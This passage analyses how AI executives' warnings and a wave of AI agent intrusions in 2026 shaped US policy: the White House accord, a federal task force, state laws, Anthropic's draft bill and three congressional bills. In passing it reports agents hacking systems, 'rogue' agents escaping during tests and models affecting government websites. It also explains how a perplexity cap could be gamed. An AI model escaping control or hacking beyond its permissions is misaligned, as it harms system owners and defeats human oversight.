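Several politicians explained their reasons at the time, which is better evidence than recollections gathered ten years later. The clearest testimony that Amodei's warning had an effect came from Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan. Rogers said the warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He had changed his view of the remedy as well as the problem, even though his party leader was telling him the opposite. But Rogers was a candidate with no vote in the Senate, and he was in a close race in a state where many people disliked AI.

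Sitting legislators more often pointed to the intrusions. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to test advanced models. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which they wrote that the recent hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the House AI task force, spoke of "warning shots". Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer held a press conference for a bill aimed at "rogue" agents like those that had escaped during tests.

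Solender gives the employees who went public more credit than their bosses for reviving older bipartisan bills. The employees' warnings came a few days before Amodei's and were harder to explain as commercial strategy. Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, gave a simpler explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

The executives still mattered. The public knew about the intrusions because the companies disclosed them, and Amodei's essay explained to non-specialists why one of them was important. Without such an explanation, people can easily ignore an incident that does little damage on somebody else's servers. But Hawley's investigation began before the essay, so it would have started even if Amodei had written nothing and the companies had reported the intrusions in a dry technical note.

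The incidents also gave people a reason to distrust those giving the warnings. Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*, reported the doubts of several House Republicans. Troy Downing, who had founded an internet company, pointed out that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work at their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott suspected large companies of using government to suppress competition. These are the same arguments that Sacks and Stigler made, now held by lawmakers who can vote on legislation.

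President Trump went further on Monday 14 September, posting that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He took their request as a sign that something was wrong, though economists would normally treat a request that hurts the person making it as a sign of sincerity.

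### The accord of 29 September

The White House meeting is the event that the essay most plausibly caused. The day after the essay was published, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies in a room together. By Tuesday he was telling reporters that he and Trump were "summoning" them. The employees' warnings and the intrusions could also have prompted the invitation, but Johnson was responding directly to executives who had said their industry was moving too fast.

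The meeting on 29 September ended in an accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed it with Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main promises: each company would set up internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check that they worked, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to write these steps into law over time.

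The text includes the outside auditors Amodei had asked for, but not the employee-level access, the limits on pace or the legal compulsion he had proposed. The accord was voluntary, and earlier that day Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Amodei told reporters afterwards that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The remedy was much closer to what Johnson and Sacks had been recommending since the weekend of the essay, that companies worried about speed should police themselves. It also suited the companies, which were already doing parts of it or had promised to. Zuckerberg described the plan to reporters and said the company leaders had drafted the principles, as Scribner, Mills and Curi reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). So insiders did influence the choice of remedy, but the insider who had given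 the warning seems to have had less say than those who were content with audits.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, and its other leaders would include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Its first job was to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

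The name followed an order that Trump had signed on the day of the accord, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Executives had spent years telling officials that superintelligence was coming and was dangerous. Trump adopted the word and called the danger a hoax. He may simply have liked how the word sounded, but the result resembles what happened with Drexler's nanotechnology, when interest in its promise lasted longer than concern about his warning.

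The task force kept some of the danger on its agenda. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until mid-February 2027 to finish. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas of risk that the report will cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

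The three areas the Trump administration was studying match three of the four that Amodei had listed in June, leaving out only automated AI research. But Biden's 2023 order, which the administration had rescinded, had already used almost the same three dangers to define the models of greatest concern: help with weapons such as biological ones, hacking, and escape from human control. Insiders probably helped write that earlier list, since their companies' own safety policies cover much the same dangers. If so, they had their influence in 2023 or earlier, and the September 2026 essay added little to it.

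The task force would have had some work to do even without the essay. The Commerce Department was already running voluntary reviews of new models, and officials had discussed a wider federal response since the spring. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes rival camps in the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon feared that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, told Curi that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately, and that everyone around the president agreed that "we need to win". The September alarm probably led the administration to create a single body sooner, but it did not settle which camp would control that body.

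### When Washington lost patience

Within six weeks of the essay, some of the people Amodei needed to persuade were tired of hearing from him. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported that lawmakers and staff in both parties wished AI founders would stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, had written to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe.

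The backlash is evidence against the view that a warning reliably gives its author authority. It also gives some support to the view that warnings harm the executives who make them, although harm they didn't expect is little evidence of sincerity. It is less clear what the backlash shows about warnings in particular, because the complaints were about different things. Senator John Curtis thought the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI to the public, which is a complaint about marketing. Other lawmakers objected that executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance.

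Administration officials were angrier about Anthropic's conduct than its predictions. Amodei was at the White House on 29 September but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies concerned once its reviews were complete. Companies in general wanted clearer rules on what to report and when. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill and the company's partial retreat from it added to the distrust.

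A warning may have made that silence more damaging to the company. Few people would expect a company that had always called its product safe to be candid about incidents. Amodei had argued that companies could not be left to choose what they disclosed, and then his own company appeared to make that choice for itself. The official might have been just as angry at a firm that had never warned anyone, but could not have accused it of hypocrisy.

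Curi names the members of Congress she quotes but not the official who accused Anthropic of hiding the ball, so readers cannot tell whether that official already disliked the company. The executives also kept their access. The task force planned to stay in close touch with AI companies, and Anthropic had been showing its draft bill to members of Congress. Executives would have been unpopular that October even if they had talked only about benefits such as cures for cancer. A majority of Americans in a poll Curi cites saw AI as bad for society, and Democrats such as Senator Chris Murphy wanted to campaign against the industry's money and data centres.

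### Why the first warning had an easier reception

The two episodes produced more similar results than the contrast between Biden and Trump suggests. In both, the White House obtained voluntary promises from the leading companies to allow outside checks, the executive branch assigned people to study the danger, and Congress passed no law in the months that followed. The episodes differed mainly in what leaders said about the problem. Sunak repeated the warning about extinction, and Biden included loss of human control in an executive order. Trump denied that there was a danger while his officials drew up plans to assess it.

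Party affiliation only partly explains this. Sunak was a Conservative who had begun with a white paper praising innovation. In 2026 Republicans disagreed with one another: Hawley wanted mandatory tests, Thune wanted a bill, Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", and Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves. Rogers sided with Amodei against Trump, which party alone would not explain.

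The executives were also asking for something harder, and a leader can accept a frightening forecast much more easily when the remedy is modest. In 2023 Sunak could agree with them by holding a summit, and Biden by ordering companies to report their safety tests. Neither had to slow AI development. In September 2026 Amodei was asking for limits on an industry whose spending on data centres had lifted economic growth and the stock market, and Trump saw AI as a winner-take-all race with China.

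The timing was also worse in 2026. Amodei published 52 days before the midterm elections, when the House was about to leave for a six-week recess. In 2023 neither Biden nor Sunak faced a national election. AI was also a newer subject then, so fewer politicians had taken positions they would have to abandon, and no super PAC had spent millions on either side. The most prominent voices in 2026 were men whose companies were preparing to sell shares, whereas academics with no such commercial interest had signed the best-known warnings of 2023.

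With only two episodes and this many differences between them, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The Senate talks offer one clue, because only the warning was new between 11 and 13 September, while party control, the president and the election date stayed the same. Thune and Klobuchar disagreed with their colleagues about mandatory testing before Amodei's essay, and the same disagreement stopped them afterwards.

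## Whether attention became law, and in whose terms

Congress passed no AI safety law after either wave of warnings, but other lawmakers wrote binding rules. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with a chapter on general-purpose models. A code of practice followed in July 2025, which companies can follow to show they comply with the act. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on their largest models until Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

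The table compares executives' requests with the nearest enacted rule and with the three main AI safety bills before Congress in early December 2026.

| Request | Who asked | Nearest enacted rule | Nearest bill in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses powerful models | Altman, May 2023 | None | MONITOR Act |
| Limits on exports of AI equipment | Amodei, July 2023 | US export rules of October 2022 | None of the three |
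| Outside tests | Amodei, July 2023 and June 2026 | EU code of practice, with exceptions | All three |
| Published safety practices | Anthropic, 2025 | SB 53, RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
| No approval before release | Altman, May 2025 | No US statute requires approval | MONITOR Act would require it |
| Government power to block a model | Amodei, June 2026 | EU AI Act, 2024 | All three |
| Limits on the pace of development | Amodei, September 2026 | None | SAFE AI Act |

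In two rows of the table, the rule came before the request. The US was already restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools nine months before Amodei asked the Senate for such limits, and the EU had given its Commission the power to withdraw a dangerous model two years before he proposed something similar for the US. He did not introduce those ideas, though he may have helped keep them under discussion. Of the requests that would constrain AI companies, only a requirement to publish safety practices became US law after an executive asked for it.

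### The licensing agency

The legal scholar Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency for AI in 2016, before Altman did. Scherer's agency would certify AI systems as safe, and the makers of uncertified systems would face heavier liability. Congress adopted neither Altman's version nor the similar one from Hawley and Blumenthal. The EU's milder rule requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks when its model crosses a threshold of computing power, but the company does not need permission to sell the model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* treats OpenAI's support for licensing as part of a broader openness to regulation in 2023, which the federal government later abandoned out of concern about overregulation.

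The idea of licensing then came back. By the summer of 2026 the Trump administration was in practice clearing the most powerful models before release, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn this into a formal licence. Licensing is therefore closer to federal law now than when Altman asked for it, although he had since spoken against prior approval. The administration's practice is a more likely source for the bill than testimony from three and a half years earlier.

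### Thresholds of computing power

In his 2023 testimony, Altman said that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence would be to measure the computing power used to train them, though he preferred to go by what a model could do. That July, researchers, some at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which suggested 10²⁶ operations as an example of a computing threshold. Biden's order used the same number in October.

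A shared number is better evidence of influence than a shared word like "safety", and insiders very probably had some influence here. But the researchers included academics, and people in Washington may already have been discussing the number when the paper came out.

After that, governments mostly copied one another. Biden's order covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Researchers usually count only floating-point operations, which are calculations with decimals, and the EU's Act uses the same measure. The words "integer or" make the American wording easy to recognise. They reappeared in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, and then in SB 53, eight months after Trump rescinded the order they came from.

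They also appear in the draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026, which *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) examines closely. The draft sets the threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of California's. The EU had used that number since 2024, so the company's text combines American wording with a European figure.

### Safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks are the best example of an idea that began inside the industry and ended up in statutes. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drew on work by the evaluator now called METR and described the tests and safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. British ministers asked the leading companies to publish similar policies before the Bletchley summit, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do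 so.

Lawmakers turned the promise into a duty. SB 53 requires a "frontier AI framework", and the EU code calls for a "Safety and Security Framework". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047. The three it considered most significant, in California, New York and Michigan, would all require large developers to publish their safety protocols. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 had described this route.

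When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it acknowledged that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The law did add penalties of up to $1 million for companies that break their published frameworks, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. But Anthropic had influenced the choice of a remedy that required little change from the company itself.

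The EU code seems to have borrowed from OpenAI too. It names four risks that developers must always assess: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 tracked nearly the same four. If the drafters did borrow the list, they kept harmful manipulation even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion, its version of that risk, in April 2025, three months before the code was finished.

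Advice from academics may instead explain California's change of approach. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group led by academics for advice, and in June 2025 it recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the group's report when he wrote SB 53. California could well have passed a disclosure law without Anthropic's support, although that support made it harder for other companies to call the law unworkable.

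### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The companies' early frameworks also defined catastrophe by counting deaths and damage. Lawmakers kept the method but used much smaller numbers.

| Text | People | Damage | What the figure decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Which risks the policy covers |
| SB 1047, 2024, vetoed | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Which harms developers must take care to prevent |
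| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | Whether a developer may release a model |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Which risks developers must assess and report on |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Whether the government may block a model |

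New York's governor had the RAISE Act rewritten to resemble California's law, so it lost its ban on releasing dangerous models but gained California's lower threshold for the number of people harmed. Both state laws count only harm from a single incident. Sixty separate cyberattacks that each killed one hospital patient would not meet the threshold, even though the total exceeds 50 deaths. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft of June 2026 left out the single-incident condition, so under that text the deaths might have counted together.

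The EU's code sets a much lower threshold, requiring a company to report within ten days if its model leads to one person's death. A reporting threshold isn't directly comparable with a threshold for blocking a model, but it shows that rules could have started with harms smaller than a catastrophe.

### When companies that warned of danger resisted the rules

In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" in itself, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023, a month after Altman called for AI licensing at a Senate hearing. Also in May, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

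OpenAI largely got what it wanted on this point. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, though it creates separate duties for them, with heavier ones for the largest. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and France, Germany and Italy made the most serious attempt to weaken the rules in November 2023. They wanted codes of conduct instead of binding duties for such models, partly to protect European firms such as Mistral, which was not known for warning of catastrophe. OpenAI's lobbying contradicts its image as a company that wanted strict rules, but it is hard to say how much that lobbying affected the result.

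SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for yearly audits. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, who ran xAI, supported it. OpenAI's argument was consistent with what Altman had asked for in 2023, but Congress was not close to passing such rules, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no rules rather than state rules.

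Anthropic changed its position on the bill once before Newsom vetoed it and again afterwards. In July 2024 it said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. In its letter, the company asked for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", which meant punishing companies that caused a catastrophe instead of telling them in advance how to prevent one. Wiener accepted several of the changes, including dropping a new state regulator. A week later Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

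Amodei described his part in this more fully on 7 December 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he said he had personally written several alternative structures for the bill, drafted most of the letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. He had thought the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one big AI company supported it or stayed neutral.

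This is unusually detailed evidence of an executive influencing a bill's text. It also supports both sides of the argument about him, since he may have weakened the bill, or tried to save what he could of it. The veto came anyway, so the concessions did not buy the law they were meant to buy. (Amodei was replying to a critic who said that Anthropic should be judged by its actions, so he had a reason to describe a lot of action.)

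By June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a release before any harm occurred, nearly the opposite of what his company had asked for two years earlier. He said he changed his position because the risks had become clear, and he may be right. But in New York, Anthropic also criticised the definitions in the first RAISE bill and then supported the milder law. In both states the company backed rules once they had moved closer to what it already did.

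Amodei also said in December that Anthropic had since worked for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He said it had also played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. If his account is right, the company now does more than follow its own practice.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Congress was already negotiating an AI bill when Amodei published his June essay. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described Anthropic's proposal as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving on "largely without its input". A draft bill followed, which Politico published on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said congressional offices wanted to see the June ideas written as a bill.

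The 37-page text leaves some penalties blank, and Rijo found no mention of Anthropic in it. The Commerce Department would oversee the most powerful models. Outside evaluators would assess them every 180 days and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they saw. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for 45 days at first.

Critics mostly objected to how hard it would be to win such a case. Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group,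 expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

There is a reasonable case for involving a court. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic's models unavailable in June, and a government that can block a company's main product could use that power to retaliate against the company. Cimino wanted protection against abuse, but agreed that the requirements could not be so strict that the power "never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

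#### The threshold of 50

Critics also thought the threshold for blocking a model, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, was too high. Cimino answered, correctly, that the figure was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". Stanciuc also notes that the draft's thresholds mirror California's.

But SB 53 uses the figure to determine which dangers a company must plan for and describe in public, while Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figure to determine when the government may act. A high figure therefore means that the company has fewer dangers to cover under SB 53, but that a dangerous model stays on sale under the draft. The standard of risk also differs, since SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", whereas under the draft the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent. If officials learned that a model would probably help someone build a weapon next year,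 they could require a California developer to plan for it, but might not be able to block the model under Anthropic's bill.

Because the Hugging Face intrusion did little damage, Commerce could have blocked the model responsible only by proving that something far worse was about to happen. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz argued that the threshold figures had always been a compromise with industry, and that after that summer's incidents the safety side no longer needed to accept the same terms.

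#### Whose law comes first

The dispute over state law concerned preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Quartz (2026) reported that in June Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal. The draft would have overridden state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, including the main parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States would have kept their laws on matters such as child safety and civil rights.

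Companies dislike following different rules in every state, and Cimino noted that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit state or federal regulation. The objection to limiting state regulation is that states would give up working laws for weaker ones that only Congress could later strengthen. Hashim adds that the draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a restriction that the rival FRONTIER Act did not include.

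In his December post, Amodei said the language on preemption was too broad and the mistakes were ultimately his responsibility. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text himself and did not consider it a formal bill. Some people online were angry that a company's chief executive designs laws at all, while Bullock complained that Anthropic's actions did not match its words.

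Congressional offices asked a company for bill language, which is strong evidence of access, and of a more useful kind than a seat at a televised hearing. But by December the main bills took the opposite approach to preemption, and Amodei's team had produced 37 pages that its opponents could quote.

### The three bills in Congress

The oldest of the three bills began as a much larger one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had moved her to support the draft. Her statement is direct testimony that a company's disclosure changed what a legislator was willing to support, though the model's hacking ability persuaded her, rather than an essay about it.

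The June draft would have required "large frontier developers" with over $500 million in revenue to publish "frontier AI frameworks", ArcaMax reported. Both terms are in SB 53, so the draft took vocabulary from state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers, including SB 53. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption did more harm than the rest did good.

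On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that came out of the same work (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). According to the think tank FAI, the bill would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures.

By 4 December there were three serious bills, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

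Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest proposal and the only one with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to begin.

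On several points these bills are closer to what campaigners wanted than to Anthropic's draft. On 16 September ARI (2026), Brad Carson's group, and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards, that independent audits be compulsory and that states keep the right to go further. The SAFE AI Act would do the first, and none of the three bills would take away the third. (The letter does not prove that the campaigners were responsible, since legislators had also watched the reaction to Anthropic's leak.)

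### Whether the SAFE AI Act echoes the executives

The SAFE AI Act is the first of these bills to deal with the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

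The bill clearly resembles Amodei's calls for embedded evaluators and limits on pace. His November essay came out the same week as the bill, probably too late to influence it, but his September essay was early enough. Anthropic is unlikely to have supplied the wording, because Cimino said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" its ideas on pacing could become policy language.

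An older text is closer to the bill. In May 2023, six days after his Senate testimony, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. It suggested that developers might agree to limit "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier" each year. That February, OpenAI had also written about limiting the growth of computing power, one of the inputs the bill would cover. "Rate of growth" is too common a phrase to show that anyone copied it, but insiders had proposed the idea in public more than three years before it appeared in a bill.

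The bill also differs from what the executives proposed. Amodei wanted companies to agree on limits with help from the government, and his embedded evaluators could come from private groups such as METR. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would employ the evaluators and could impose the limits, and companies would also be liable for harm. If Amodei's essay did inspire this part of the bill, the drafters kept his remedy but gave the government control of it.

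### Who chooses the yardstick

Limiting the growth of AI capabilities requires a way to measure them, and at the end of November the two leading companies began to argue about one. Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that laboratories prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

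Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability for each possible next piece. Suppose it gives the four pieces that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. In effect, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

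This measure has advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and it does not depend on exam questions that models will soon have mastered. It also tracks ability more closely than computing power does, because a company that trains more efficiently will have a better model for the same amount of computing.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward after it has learned to predict text. A company could then keep its perplexity just inside the limit while training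 the model to become much better at hacking. (Kaplan knows the measure well. He led the 2020 study that made prediction error the standard way to forecast how models improve with size.)

Kaplan's objections seem strong, but they come from a competitor, and the choice of measure could favour one company over another. A limit on perplexity would hold back companies that relied most on better text prediction and spare those that relied more on reinforcement learning. The choice of test passage also matters, because OpenAI's published record used its own code, which outsiders cannot read, and a model trained on similar code would look more advanced than an equally able model that was not.

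According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would leave such details to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need outside technical advice. The companies have the data and have already started to make their cases. When regulators last needed a number for AI, they chose one that a group including company researchers had offered as an example. That number is still in California law three years later.
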